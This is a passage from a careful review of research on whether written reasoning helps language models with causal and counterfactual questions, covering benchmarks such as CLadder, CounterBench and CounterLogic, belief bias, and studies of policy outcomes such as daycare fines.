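Whatever the cause, accuracy rose to about 90% in four models, between 14 and 31 points above their CausalCoT scores. GPT-4o got all of the simplest questions right, but only 76.5% of those with a common cause. The two GPT-3 models gained nothing over the standard prompt, presumably because they couldn't follow the instructions. Chen and colleagues also had the models pass the calculation to causal inference software, and accuracy stayed near 50%. They had to rebuild that software from a published description, so the low accuracy may be due more to their version than to the idea.

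CoIn also changed the kind of mistake models made. In a sample of 50 replies, inference errors fell from 86% to 46% of all errors, while misread relations, which better reasoning steps can't correct, rose from 12% to 50%. The total number of errors also fell. If these shares held for GPT-4o, its inference errors would have dropped from about 21 to 5 per hundred questions, and its misreadings would have risen from 3 to 5.

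Chen and colleagues tested CoIn on CLadder's counterfactual questions using two Gemini 1.5 models, and it scored 79.0%. CausalCoT, the method introduced with CLadder, scored 64.8%, almost the same as the standard prompt's 64.2%.

### The 2026 scores

In an appendix to *The Illusion of What If* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues give CounterBench scores for six frontier models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 85.7%, GPT-5.5 83.6%, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 both 80.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.3% and Qwen3-Max 76.7%. These scores are far above what most models got with a standard prompt in 2025, but below DeepSeek-V3's score with CoIn.

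These figures don't measure how much reasoning helps. Wang and colleagues didn't test the same models on direct answers, and they don't report the prompt or the number of questions. A single run through all 1,200 questions can't produce their exact figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 85.71%. The newer models may do better because they reason at length, because their training improved them in other ways, or because their training data included similar questions.

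Clarke and colleagues ran CounterBench with reasoning on and off, and their results contradict those of Wang and colleagues. GPT-5.5 scored 51.9% without reasoning and 50.3% with it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.3% and 52.1%. All eleven language models tested without extra training scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, which might explain the low scores without reasoning but is unlikely to explain those with it. Neither paper explains why the results differ. Since GPT-5.5 with reasoning gets 94.0% on CLadder's nearest equivalent, its 50.3% on CounterBench seems more likely to reflect a fault in the set-up than the model's ability, though nobody has shown where the fault is.

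Clarke and colleagues also tested a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on CounterBench, using only surface features such as question length and the presence of certain words. It scored 79.1%. If that result is sound, many of the answers can be predicted from surface features, so a score of 80% is weak evidence of causal reasoning.

### What reasoning adds on CLadder

CLadder also has patterns that reveal some answers. Many questions about the effect of an action first list two probabilities, and comparing them is enough to answer correctly, whatever the graph looks like. Another type of question asks whether one thing affects another, and the answer is always no. After training on CLadder questions, the random forest answered 86.8% correctly overall.

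Language models may well use the same shortcuts, because copies of CLadder have been online since 2023. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the background and the description of the graph, five frontier models lost at most 4.2 points. This isn't conclusive, because a good reader could often guess the graph from the probabilities listed later in the question. There is stronger evidence from a test in which they deleted all the probabilities. The models still scored well above 50%, even though the answers could no longer be calculated. In one case, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when "hard" was removed from "hard-working".

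So the overall scores deserve less weight. The study is useful because it ran three models on the same 9,866 new questions, with reasoning off and at a medium setting, and broke down the results by type.

On questions about the effect of an action, where the shortcut works, the models scored 94% to 97% without reasoning and 2 to 5 points higher with it. On counterfactual questions without probabilities, like the one about the candle, the random forest did no better than chance. Reasoning added 21 to 27 points on these questions, raising GPT-5.2 from 62.2% to 88.9%, GPT-5.5 from 70.1% to 94.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 72.2% to 93.4%.

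This is much better evidence than a comparison between different models. A language model might still have found some pattern that the random forest missed, but a pattern in the wording should also help direct answers, and those were poor.

### Factors the question leaves out

None of this tests Pearl's first step very hard. Vashishtha and colleagues designed their hidden-number programs to do so, and they wrote word problems on the same principle. In one, an office orders lunch at $68 a tray, with 14% off the price of the food and an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the model has to work out what eleven would have cost.

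Six trays at $68 come to $408, or $350.88 after the discount. The other $3.00 must be fees, so the fee is 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays cost $748, or $643.28 after the discount, and $5.50 in fees brings the total to $648.78.

GPT-4o solved 93.1% of such problems when they included the hidden amount and 68.6% when they didn't. All eight models compared did worse without it. But a model can sometimes answer correctly without inferring the fee. Every charge in the lunch problem is per tray, so dividing $353.88 by 6 and multiplying by 11 gives the right answer, $648.78. This shortcut fails on other problems in the set that have a flat fee.

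Questions about the programs can also have more than one right answer. Suppose a program multiplies its input by a hidden number from 0 to 5 and returns the remainder after division by 6. The input was 2 and the output was 4. The hidden number could be 2, since 2 × 2 = 4, or 5, since 2 × 5 = 10 leaves 4. For an input of 3, the output would have been 0 or 3, and a fully correct reply gives both. A model that finds only the 2 reasons soundly but gives an incomplete answer.

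A model can write out steps without doing the inference. In one reply that Vashishtha and colleagues reproduce, the model assumes that the hidden number is 3 because the problem would otherwise be too complex. Other replies divide the problem into more and more cases or try values one by one. Trying each value seems a good method when there are only six, but it becomes impractical with long loops and several hidden numbers.

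To test whether training can fix this, Vashishtha and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on programs with simple if-else branches. In supervised training, the models learned to imitate a larger reasoning model's solutions. In reinforcement training, they wrote their own solutions and were rewarded when the final answers were exactly right. The table shows the percentage of fully correct replies from the 7-billion-parameter model.

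| Test programs | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple if-else branches, as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer if-else branches | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Three hidden numbers | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| While loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Reinforcement training generalised better than supervised training. It improved all three models on the word problems, although they had practised only on code, whereas supervised training failed there. Vashishtha and colleagues also state that supervised training lowers accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. For this model, it did so on while loops but helped somewhat with longer branches and extra hidden numbers.

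The success of reinforcement training was also limited. It more than doubled the score on while loops, but only to 8.1%, compared with 63.1% for the larger model that supplied the worked solutions. According to the automated grader, the reinforcement-trained models usually went through the inference, the change and the recalculation in order, but often made arithmetic mistakes. The comparison is between two ways of learning to write steps and doesn't include direct answers, so it doesn't show how much the steps themselves contributed.

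### Correct derivations marked wrong

CLadder supplies a formula as well as a yes-or-no answer for each question, so researchers can grade a model's derivation. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* that checking whether the model's formula matches the one in the answer key marks many equivalent formulas wrong.

In the tutoring example, P(pass | tutoring) is the share of tutored pupils who pass, and P(pass | do(tutoring)) is the share who would pass if we gave everyone tutoring. If nothing influences both who gets tutoring and who passes, the two are equal, and a model that gives one when the answer key has the other is correct. If richer parents buy tutoring and also help their children in other ways, the two differ, and the same answer is wrong. Whether the formulas match therefore depends on the causal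 graph, so a grader can't tell just by comparing their text.

DoVerifier, a program by He and colleagues, uses three rules that Pearl worked out for such formulas. If the graph meets certain conditions, the rules allow us to drop an irrelevant observation, swap an action for an observation, or drop an action that has no effect. The program applies every rule it can to one formula, then does the same to each result, and accepts the answer if it reaches the other formula within 20 steps. It recognized all of the more than 10,000 artificial pairs that He and colleagues built to be equivalent.

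The share of correct formulas that exact matching missed varied a lot between models. Mistral-7B's score on CLadder rose from 58% with exact matching to 94% with DoVerifier, and the base Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 57% to 73%. The instruction-tuned version of Llama rose only from 88% to 90%, because it already wrote most of its formulas in the expected form. GPT-4o was not an adequate substitute for DoVerifier as the judge, since it passed only 66% of the instruction-tuned Llama's formulas and so must have rejected many that matched the key exactly.

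However, the corrected scores may be too high. Most of the formulas that DoVerifier newly accepted contained an action where the answer key had an observation. A question about the effect of tutoring already asks for P(pass | do(tutoring)), so a model that writes this formula may have done little more than restate the question. The hard part is turning it into something that can be calculated from data, and DoVerifier supplies those steps itself. DoVerifier can also work from a graph that the model drew, in which case it may accept a formula that follows correctly from a misreading of the problem.

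He and his colleagues also tried using the program to improve answers. When it flagged possible faults and Llama 3.1 8B had one more attempt, the model's score rose from 73% to 93%. They acknowledge that some of this gain could come from simply asking twice.

Having several right answers also causes problems for voting, a popular way of using written reasoning in which a model solves a problem several times and the most common answer is taken. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of a model's attempts are right but are split evenly between four different answers, while the other 40% all make the same mistake. Each right answer gets 15% of the vote, so the mistake wins, and taking more attempts makes this result more certain.

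They tested this on questions that ask for any one valid answer, such as a set of variables to adjust for when estimating an effect. Voting got about 30% right. A program that checked each attempt against the causal graph and chose the best-scoring one got 42.1%. The program had an advantage because, on these questions, it checked validity by the same criterion as the final grading. But 11 of the 21 valid answers that Vaidya and colleagues audited differed from the one in the answer key, so exact matching would have marked them wrong.

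## Premises that contradict what the model knows

CounterBench uses invented words to exclude the model's prior knowledge, but other tests use premises that contradict it. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives the example "All mammals walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales walk." The argument is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but the conclusion is false. "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because the same form would let us conclude that mice are insects from the premises that all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen.

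People tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones, which psychologists call belief bias. Language models have a similar bias. Writing out the reasoning steps could reduce it, or make it worse through premise drift.

### CounterLogic

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, built a test called CounterLogic from ten sets of three nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. A program turns these into true sentences, such as "All cats are felines", and false ones, such as "Some cats are not felines". It then puts the sentences into nine logical forms. One of the forms is "p or q; not p; therefore q", which could produce this argument:

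- Either no Siamese are cats, or some cats are not felines.
- Some Siamese are cats.
- Therefore, some cats are not felines.

The second line rules out the first option, so the false conclusion follows. CounterLogic has 200 questions for each form. Half of the arguments are valid. The conclusion fits known facts in half of the valid arguments and half of the invalid ones, so a model that only judged whether the conclusion was true would get half the answers right.

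Joishy and colleagues use a pair of questions to show how prior knowledge can disrupt step-by-step reasoning. The first has two premises: if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes; and some aircraft are not planes. The question is whether there are any cars that aren't vehicles.

1. If all cars were vehicles, all aircraft would be planes.
2. Some aircraft are not planes.
3. So not all cars are vehicles, and the answer is yes.

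A small reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's output), repeatedly answered no. It wrote that the condition under which all aircraft would be planes "is not met", which is almost the answer, since the condition is that all cars are vehicles. But it then wrote that the information didn't address the question.

The other question swaps "cars" and "vehicles", so the conclusion, that some vehicles aren't cars, is true. The model correctly answered yes, but its reasoning was no better. It called the inference a fallacy and then made it anyway. Prior knowledge seems to have determined both answers.

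### Eleven models, six sets of questions

Joishy and colleagues tested eleven models on CounterLogic and five other sets of questions. They told the models to ignore whether the premises were true and to explain their reasoning step by step. On valid arguments, accuracy averaged 72% when the conclusion fitted known facts and 58% when it contradicted them.

In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of correct answers when the conclusion fits known facts, and the second is the percentage when it doesn't. The last two columns show the reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1.

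| Questions | Average of all eleven | o3-mini | R1 distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Syllogisms (two premises) | 95.7 / 68.5 | 89.7 / 89.7 | 98.6 / 97.6 |
| CounterLogic | 75.6 / 71.3 | 83.3 / 81.2 | 86.6 / 82.7 |
| LogicBench (formal logic in words) | 81.5 / 63.7 | 84.3 / 69.0 | 85.9 / 77.2 |
| FOLIO (deductions from stories) | 88.5 / 73.1 | 90.9 / 76.1 | 94.6 / 79.3 |
| KNOT, explicit conflict with a passage | 58.9 / 54.7 | 60.5 / 56.2 | 43.0 / 57.4 |
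| KNOT, implicit conflict | 32.3 / 19.1 | 35.2 / 16.9 | 42.7 / 19.9 |

Only the first two sets come with labels showing which conclusions are true. For the other four, Joishy and colleagues asked the models whether each conclusion was true and sorted the questions by the models' answers. The two groups of questions may therefore differ in difficulty as well as in believability. KNOT had about fifteen conflicting questions for every consistent one.

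I would therefore rely mostly on the first two rows, where the two reasoning models have gaps of 0 to 4 points. On the syllogisms, the gap for the other nine models averages 33 points. This suggests that training a model to reason helps it set aside what it knows, although the two reasoning models differ from the other nine in more ways than this training.

Joishy and colleagues lengthened the arguments by adding links to their "if … then" chains, and the gap didn't widen. If premise drift built up with each step, the gap should have grown. But the added statements were all true, so the longer arguments contained no more falsehoods than the shorter ones.

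The logical form mattered much more. The gap was over 30 points for the "p or q" form above and for another form with negation, the destructive dilemma (if p then q; if r then s; not q or not s; therefore not p or not r). It was minimal for "if p then q; p; therefore q". In Joishy and colleagues' results, all nine forms have the same number of questions and the overall gap is about 4 points, so two gaps of over 30 mean that the other seven forms show no gap on average. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the failure as universal across the nine forms.

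### What the steps add

These results don't measure the gain from reasoning, because the models had to explain their steps under both conditions. In a small side comparison on syllogisms, Joishy and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting raised accuracy over direct answers. But models still did best with true conclusions, worse with nonsense words and worst with false conclusions.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, made a fuller comparison, using syllogisms built from the same ten sets of categories. They told ten models either to reply only "valid" or "invalid", or to think step by step and then give a final answer. The table shows the models' average accuracy, in percent.

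| Argument | Conclusion | Direct answer | Step by step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 97.6 | 98.5 | 0.9 |
| Valid | False | 63.8 | 92.2 | 28.4 |
| Invalid | True | 79.6 | 92.2 | 12.6 |
| Invalid | False | 92.5 | 96.5 | 4.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most where logic and prior knowledge conflicted. On valid arguments with false conclusions, Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 32% to 93%. The exception was Qwen3-32B, which already scored 90% without the steps and fell slightly to 87% with them.

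With step-by-step reasoning, the gap on valid arguments was about 6 points in Bertolazzi and colleagues' study, but 27 points in Joishy and colleagues' study, which used syllogisms from the same earlier collection. Results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that the gap may have been larger in the second study because the model didn't reason when it was supposed to. It correctly judged about 28% of the valid arguments with false conclusions in that study. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' study, it scored 29% when it answered directly and 71% when it reasoned in steps.

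The order of the answer and the reasoning may explain this. Joishy and colleagues asked for a yes or no and an explanation, so a model could answer first and justify its answer afterwards, while Bertolazzi and colleagues asked for the reasoning first. The order would matter less for o3-mini and the R1 distillation, which reason before they reply, and those two had almost no gap on the syllogisms. If so, much of the 27-point gap comes from answers that models gave without reasoning first.

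However, step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to remove the underlying confusion between validity and truth. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged a model's internal activity when it judged arguments valid and when it judged them invalid, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction for validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way, using statements the model judged true or false. The two directions were similar, and pushing the activity along the truth direction could change a model's verdict on validity. Step-by-step prompting improved the verdicts but didn't make the two directions significantly less similar.

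The benefit also varies with the model. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) scored six models by multiplying accuracy by one minus the belief-bias gap. A model with 80% accuracy and a 20-point gap gets 64. Step-by-step prompting raised the average from 58.1 to 72.0, but Mistral-7B improved only from 30.2 to 34.3. The average rose to 97.0 when Maraia and colleagues shifted the models' internal activity towards the pattern that the same arguments produce with letters instead of words, which suggests that the models could handle the logic but the meaning of the words interfered.

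Poddar and colleagues found no significant benefit from a step-by-step prompt in 14 models. But the prompt also required a one-word reply, which left no room to write any steps. Four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a bias of less than 2 points. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next had a bias of 28 points and rejected more than half of the valid arguments, so training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will judge arguments by their logic.

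### Flag and Reason

Joishy and colleagues also propose a remedy, Flag and Reason. The model first gets the conclusion alone and says, in one word, whether it is factually correct. Then, in the same conversation, it gets the whole argument with the usual instructions. They report that this cut the average gap from 14 points to 7 and raised accuracy by 4 points. (The scores for the individual models put the remaining gap nearer 8.)

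Nearly all of the narrowing came from two sets of questions. The gap fell from 27 points to 11 on Hierarchical Syllogisms and from 18 to 1 on LogicBench, and changed by less than 2 points on each of the others. Some of the improvement on LogicBench was overcorrection. Llama 3.1 8B went from scoring 5 points higher when the conclusion was true to scoring 45 points higher when it was false. This lowered the average gap, even though the model's overall accuracy on LogicBench fell from 66.2% to 63.3%.

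It helped the reasoning models very little. Averaged over the six sets, accuracy rose by 1 point for o3-mini and fell slightly for the R1 distillation, and neither model's gap narrowed.

Joishy and colleagues think that models fail to suppress beliefs that conflict with the premises, and that flagging the conflict helps them separate what they know from what follows from the premises. To support this, they labelled each sentence in the reasoning texts by its function, then regenerated the text with and without it to see how much the later sentences changed. In ordinary reasoning, sentences that retrieved facts or expressed uncertainty had a lot of influence. When the conflict was flagged, sentences that carried out deductions had more influence.

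This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it. Their "fact retrieval" label covers details of the problem as well as outside facts. In the two printed replies about cars and vehicles, every sentence with that label restates or comments on the question, and none brings in outside knowledge. They also compared how much text each function took up in cases where flagging had turned a wrong answer into a right one, but a successful argument will usually contain more deduction and less confusion regardless of why it succeeded.

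The extra text seems unlikely to explain the improvement, since the first reply is a single word. Clearer instructions are a more plausible explanation. The added wording isn't enough by itself, because the benefit disappeared when Joishy and colleagues put both requests into one prompt. But separate turns may make it clearer that the question after "Is this true?" is about something else. A first turn that asked about an unrelated statement, or one that only warned of false conclusions, would help distinguish these explanations. The overcorrection on LogicBench is also evidence against the idea that models separate the two judgments, because a model that did so should do equally well with true and false conclusions.

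### If Paris were in Italy

Like a sum in base nine, a CounterLogic question contains every premise the model needs, so the model could safely ignore everything else it knows. Many other counterfactual questions require some of that knowledge. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) ask which country the Eiffel Tower would stand in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

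The experiment used yes-or-no questions about causes. Each prompt stated that one event causes another, and the model had to combine this with knowledge from its training. The experiment compared GPT-4o answering directly, GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting, a fine-tuned GPT-4o (one given additional training) and GPT-5 in thinking mode.

- *The premise confirms prior knowledge.* Told that heavy rain causes flooding, does it damage infrastructure? All four got at least 90% right.
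- *The premise adds something new.* Told that heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables, does it improve his health? Accuracy was 60–75% without fine-tuning and about 90% with it.
- *The premise contradicts prior knowledge.* Told that heavy rain makes deserts expand, does it promote the growth of cacti? Accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and fine-tuning helped only marginally.
- *The premise is irrelevant.* Told that fatty food causes heart attacks, does heavy rain cause flooding? All did well, and GPT-5 was nearly perfect.

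Neither chain-of-thought prompting nor GPT-5's reasoning was enough for the models to answer well when the premise contradicted what they had learned. The comparison between prompts is imperfect because only the direct prompt encouraged the model to extrapolate beyond the context. I also doubt that the contradictory questions always have one right answer. If heavy rain made deserts expand, cacti might benefit from the extra desert or suffer from the extra rain. Some of the near-chance accuracy may reflect disagreement about which other facts still hold.

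Yamin and colleagues used 160 examples with written reasoning for the fine-tuning. To see what such training teaches, they also trained small networks from scratch on an artificial web of facts, then fine-tuned them on counterfactual questions. The networks soon learned to repeat whatever name appeared in the premise. This works when the premise is about the Eiffel Tower and contains the answer, but it fails when the premise puts New York in Canada and the question is still about the Eiffel Tower. The networks never did well on such irrelevant premises, although these made up a third of the training examples.

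The networks had no trouble learning to write out two-step chains of ordinary facts, so the new format wasn't the obstacle. They also scored close to 100% on all the counterfactual questions when Yamin and colleagues included such questions in the original training. The fine-tuned networks lacked a way to tell when the premise mattered.

### Tests from 2026

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. The questions required the same reasoning for both versions. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the invented versions. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

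Mixtures of real and invented details were even harder. Accuracy fell until about half of the details had been replaced, then partly recovered. An article about Apollo with the wrong dates may conflict with what the model learned in training, whereas an article about a completely fictional space programme contains little that would.

More reasoning raised accuracy but didn't close the gap between the real and invented articles. The reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B beat the ordinary version by 15.0 points on the real articles and by 12.6 on the invented ones. Tighidet and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning within a single model, GPT-OSS-20B. It scored 87.7% on the invented articles at low effort, 89.9% at medium and 88.3% at high, and it did better on the real articles at every setting.

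Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the answer for the original article, so the models weren't usually falling back on real-world facts. This is some evidence against premise drift as the main problem, but it comes from the fully invented articles, which contain little that could cue the real answer. The half-replaced articles would be a better test.

The effect of longer reasoning on related biases seems to depend on the model and the test. *DERELAB* (2026) reports that nearly all the models it covers update too little on evidence that contradicts an earlier belief, and that turning on extended thinking suppressed this bias in Qwen3-32B. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) covers a wider range of cognitive biases and reports that none of its seven models became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer, with limits of up to 8,192 tokens of thinking.

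## Policy questions whose answers defy intuition

A question about a real policy usually doesn't contain everything a model needs to answer it, unlike a syllogism about walking whales, which can be judged from its text alone. The answer depends on how people reacted to the policy, and a sensible guess about that can be wrong.

The best-known example comes from ten Israeli daycare centres where parents often collected their children late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) had six of the centres fine late parents. They call the prediction that a fine will reduce lateness "extremely plausible", but more parents came late, and the number didn't fall when the centres dropped the fine. They think parents had felt obliged to be on time, and the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy.

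### How plausible steps reach the wrong sign

Suppose we ask a model what would have happened to lateness if the centres had not introduced the fine. It has to choose between "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change". The right answer is "decrease", but a model could reason like this:

1. A fine makes it more expensive to be late.
2. People do less of what costs them more.
3. So the fine reduced lateness.
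4. Without the fine, lateness would have been higher, and the answer is "increase".

The first two steps are reasonable, and the last follows from the third. The third step is wrong because it assumes that the fine changed only the price of being late. A more thorough model would also write that a fine can remove the guilt, which increases lateness. It would then need the data or a memory of the published result to decide which effect was larger, since it couldn't work that out by reasoning about the two mechanisms.

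The model can also make a mistake at the fourth step. The question is about the absence of the fine, so the model has to reverse the sign of the effect. If it correctly recalls that lateness rose but doesn't reverse the sign, it will also answer "increase". If it got the effect wrong as well, and treated the fine as having reduced lateness, the two errors cancel and it will give the correct answer, "decrease".

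### Forty policies, five prompts

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, the independent researcher Yanjie He (2026) put 40 questions, including the daycare question, to GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each question concerns a published finding, which He labelled obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. Each model answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials.

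Fourteen of the questions have yes-or-no answers. They reveal little because the correct answer is always no, the models scored 98.7% on them, and none of the cases is obvious. The other 26 offer three choices, as in the daycare example. Thirteen of these are obvious, five are ambiguous and eight are counter-intuitive.

The step-by-step prompt is an instruction to consider the causal channels and any other explanations before answering. The structured prompt presents the same steps as a template. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to three-way questions, averaged over the four models. The figures for the other 18 cases can be calculated from He's totals.

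| Prompt | Counter-intuitive (8 cases) | Obvious or ambiguous (18 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 70 | 73 |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 65 | 48 |
| Step by step | 84 | 97 |
| Structured | 85 | 98 |
| Misleading claim | 42 | 31 |

Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on the obvious cases and by 13.8 on the counter-intuitive ones, where it rose from 70% to 83.8%. He calls this difference a "chain-of-thought paradox", though reasoning helped in both groups. The room for improvement in each group doesn't fully explain the difference, because the steps removed nearly half of the errors on counter-intuitive cases and at least 87% of those on obvious ones.

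He's regression expresses the same result in odds ratios. The step-by-step prompt multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 17.3 on obvious cases and by about 4.8 (17.3 × 0.278) on counter-intuitive ones. If a model is right half the time (odds of 1), the prompt would raise its accuracy to about 95% on obvious cases (17.3/18.3) and 83% on counter-intuitive ones (4.8/5.8).

The percentages alone give a lower odds ratio for counter-intuitive cases than the regression does. The odds rose from 2.3 (70/30) to 5.2 (83.8/16.2), a ratio of 2.2. The two figures needn't match, because the regression compares answers to the same case instead of pooling easy and hard ones, and it includes the yes-or-no questions.

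Accuracy on counter-intuitive cases fell sharply, to 41.6%, with the misleading prompt, which falsely claims that the policy had no meaningful effect. The prompt attributes this claim to "some analysts", though He describes it as an "analyst consensus". The fall may be partly due to a confusing question, since the prompt asks both whether the model agrees and whether the outcome would have been "essentially the same", but accepts only the three usual answers. None of the prompts combined the false claim with a request for step-by-step reasoning, so we don't know whether reasoning would have helped.

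### Is intuition to blame?

The models' direct answers seem to have been about as accurate on obvious cases as on counter-intuitive ones. They should have been much more accurate on obvious cases if intuition were misleading the models. The totals reported by He imply that direct answers were right between 69% and 73% of the time on obvious cases, compared with 70% on counter-intuitive ones. Over all five prompts, average accuracy was 68.2% on obvious cases and 69% on counter-intuitive ones.

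Something else must have made the obvious questions hard, and a good candidate is that the right answer is the opposite of the policy's effect. One of these questions is about California's 1988 tobacco control programme, which reduced smoking. The right answer is "increase", but a model that simply reports the programme's effect will answer "decrease". When the right answer was "increase", 72% of the models' wrong answers were "decrease". He attributes this to intuitive but mistaken beliefs about causes, but a model that missed the reversal would give the same answer.

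Missed reversals could even produce most of the paradox. Suppose direct answers miss the reversal 27% of the time, written steps never miss it, and the steps never change a model's underlying prediction about a policy. Suppose also that these predictions are right for every obvious policy and about 84% of the counter-intuitive ones. The steps would then raise accuracy on obvious cases from 73% to 100%.

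On counter-intuitive cases, direct answers would be right 0.84 × 0.73 + 0.16 × 0.27 = 66% of the time. The second term covers models that make both mistakes. The steps would raise this to 84%, a gain of 18 points. This gain and the 27-point gain are not far from the published ones, even though intuition would not have biased any reasoning. The models would still know less about the counter-intuitive policies, but that is a different problem from biased reasoning. The models' replies could settle the question, but He's paper doesn't print them.

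The question is also ambiguous. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated their experiment in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, and lateness stayed level in the centres without a fine. "No significant change" therefore fairly describes what would have happened without one. Econometricians might well read the question this way, and 65% of the errors under the econometrician prompt were "no significant change" answers. He attributes them to excessive hedging.

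The differences between models are also evidence against a general effect of intuition. Across all prompts, GPT-5.2 answered 94.5% of the counter-intuitive three-way questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 73.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 64.8% and GPT-4.1 43.2%. Only GPT-4.1 did worse on these questions than on three-way questions in general. GPT-5.2 did about equally well on both, and the two Claude models did slightly better on the counter-intuitive ones.

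This spread may be weak evidence about economic reasoning. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) asked models for the direction of effects reported in leading economics and finance journals, with no reversal needed. GPT-5.2 got 72.9% of the economics questions right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 73.4%.

He calls intuitiveness the dominant factor because differences between cases account for 67% of the variance that remains in the regression. But the regression already includes the intuitiveness labels, so the labels don't explain this variation. A case one standard deviation harder than average has about 13 times lower odds of a correct answer, and nobody has shown why some cases are so much harder than others.

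There are only eight counter-intuitive three-way cases, so one or two can change the result. The score was 38% on right-to-carry gun laws, which He's source finds increased violent crime, and 39% on the daycare fines. The other six cases averaged about 79%, well above the obvious cases.

The labels are uncertain because He assigned them alone. Three annotators, trained in economics, statistics and medicine, then tried to predict all 40 findings, and each got 63–65% right. Their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Using the annotators' accuracy in place of the labels gave similar results, according to He. The paper also cites the smaller gain from reasoning as support for the labels, but this is circular because the labels define the group with the smaller gain.

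Some of the answers are also disputed, as he acknowledges for the right-to-carry laws. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) described the daycare scenario to people in online surveys, and respondents anticipated less lateness when there was a fine. Metcalf and colleagues note that a survey is not a field experiment. Lateness rose under the fine again in the second field study, so the answer key is probably right about these daycare centres, but it would be reasonable for a model to predict that fines deter lateness elsewhere.

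### Remembering the result

He deliberately chose prominent studies, so a model may remember the finding instead of working it out. If so, writing out steps might help the model recall the study rather than weigh the mechanisms. He found no relation between a study's citations and the models' accuracy, and concludes that the models have the knowledge but fail to reason with it. The lack of a relation is weak evidence for that conclusion, since all 40 studies are well known and a citation count doesn't show what a particular model remembers.

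*EconCausal* has a better test for recall, in which Lee and colleagues asked models to identify the paper each question came from. In a sample of 68 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right title, author and journal for 78%, and GPT-5.2 for 7%. Models were not consistently more accurate on the questions whose source they could identify. This doesn't rule out recall, because a model can recall a finding without being able to name its source.

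There is also better evidence that expectations affect the answers. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on effects about which supporters of free markets and supporters of government intervention would expect different results. The models averaged 70.3% accuracy when the published finding matched the interventionist expectation and 59.8% when it matched the free-market one. Matching the questions for difficulty narrowed the gap only to 9.5 points. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), language models correctly predicted the results of 78% of 276 economics experiments but did worse on those about social norms, ethnicity and ethical dilemmas, which would include the daycare fines. Neither study shows how written reasoning affects these expectations.

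### Ten attempts at the same mistake

Taking the most common of several answers helps when the mistakes are scattered. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt, and each question has one tempting wrong answer. A vote of ten attempts would be right about 90% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. But if the model always gets the same 70% of the questions right, voting leaves its accuracy at 70%.

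He's results are closer to the second situation. Voting over the ten repetitions raised accuracy on counter-intuitive three-way questions from 69% to 71.9%. He infers that the models hold stable but incorrect beliefs about causes. They may also have misread the question the same way each time. The figures include the misleading prompt, which made the same false claim in all ten attempts. The paper reports no separate result for voting with the step-by-step prompt.

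Reasoning can make a model's mistakes more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, mostly on mathematics and science questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of four-option science questions, the probability of a match rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model.

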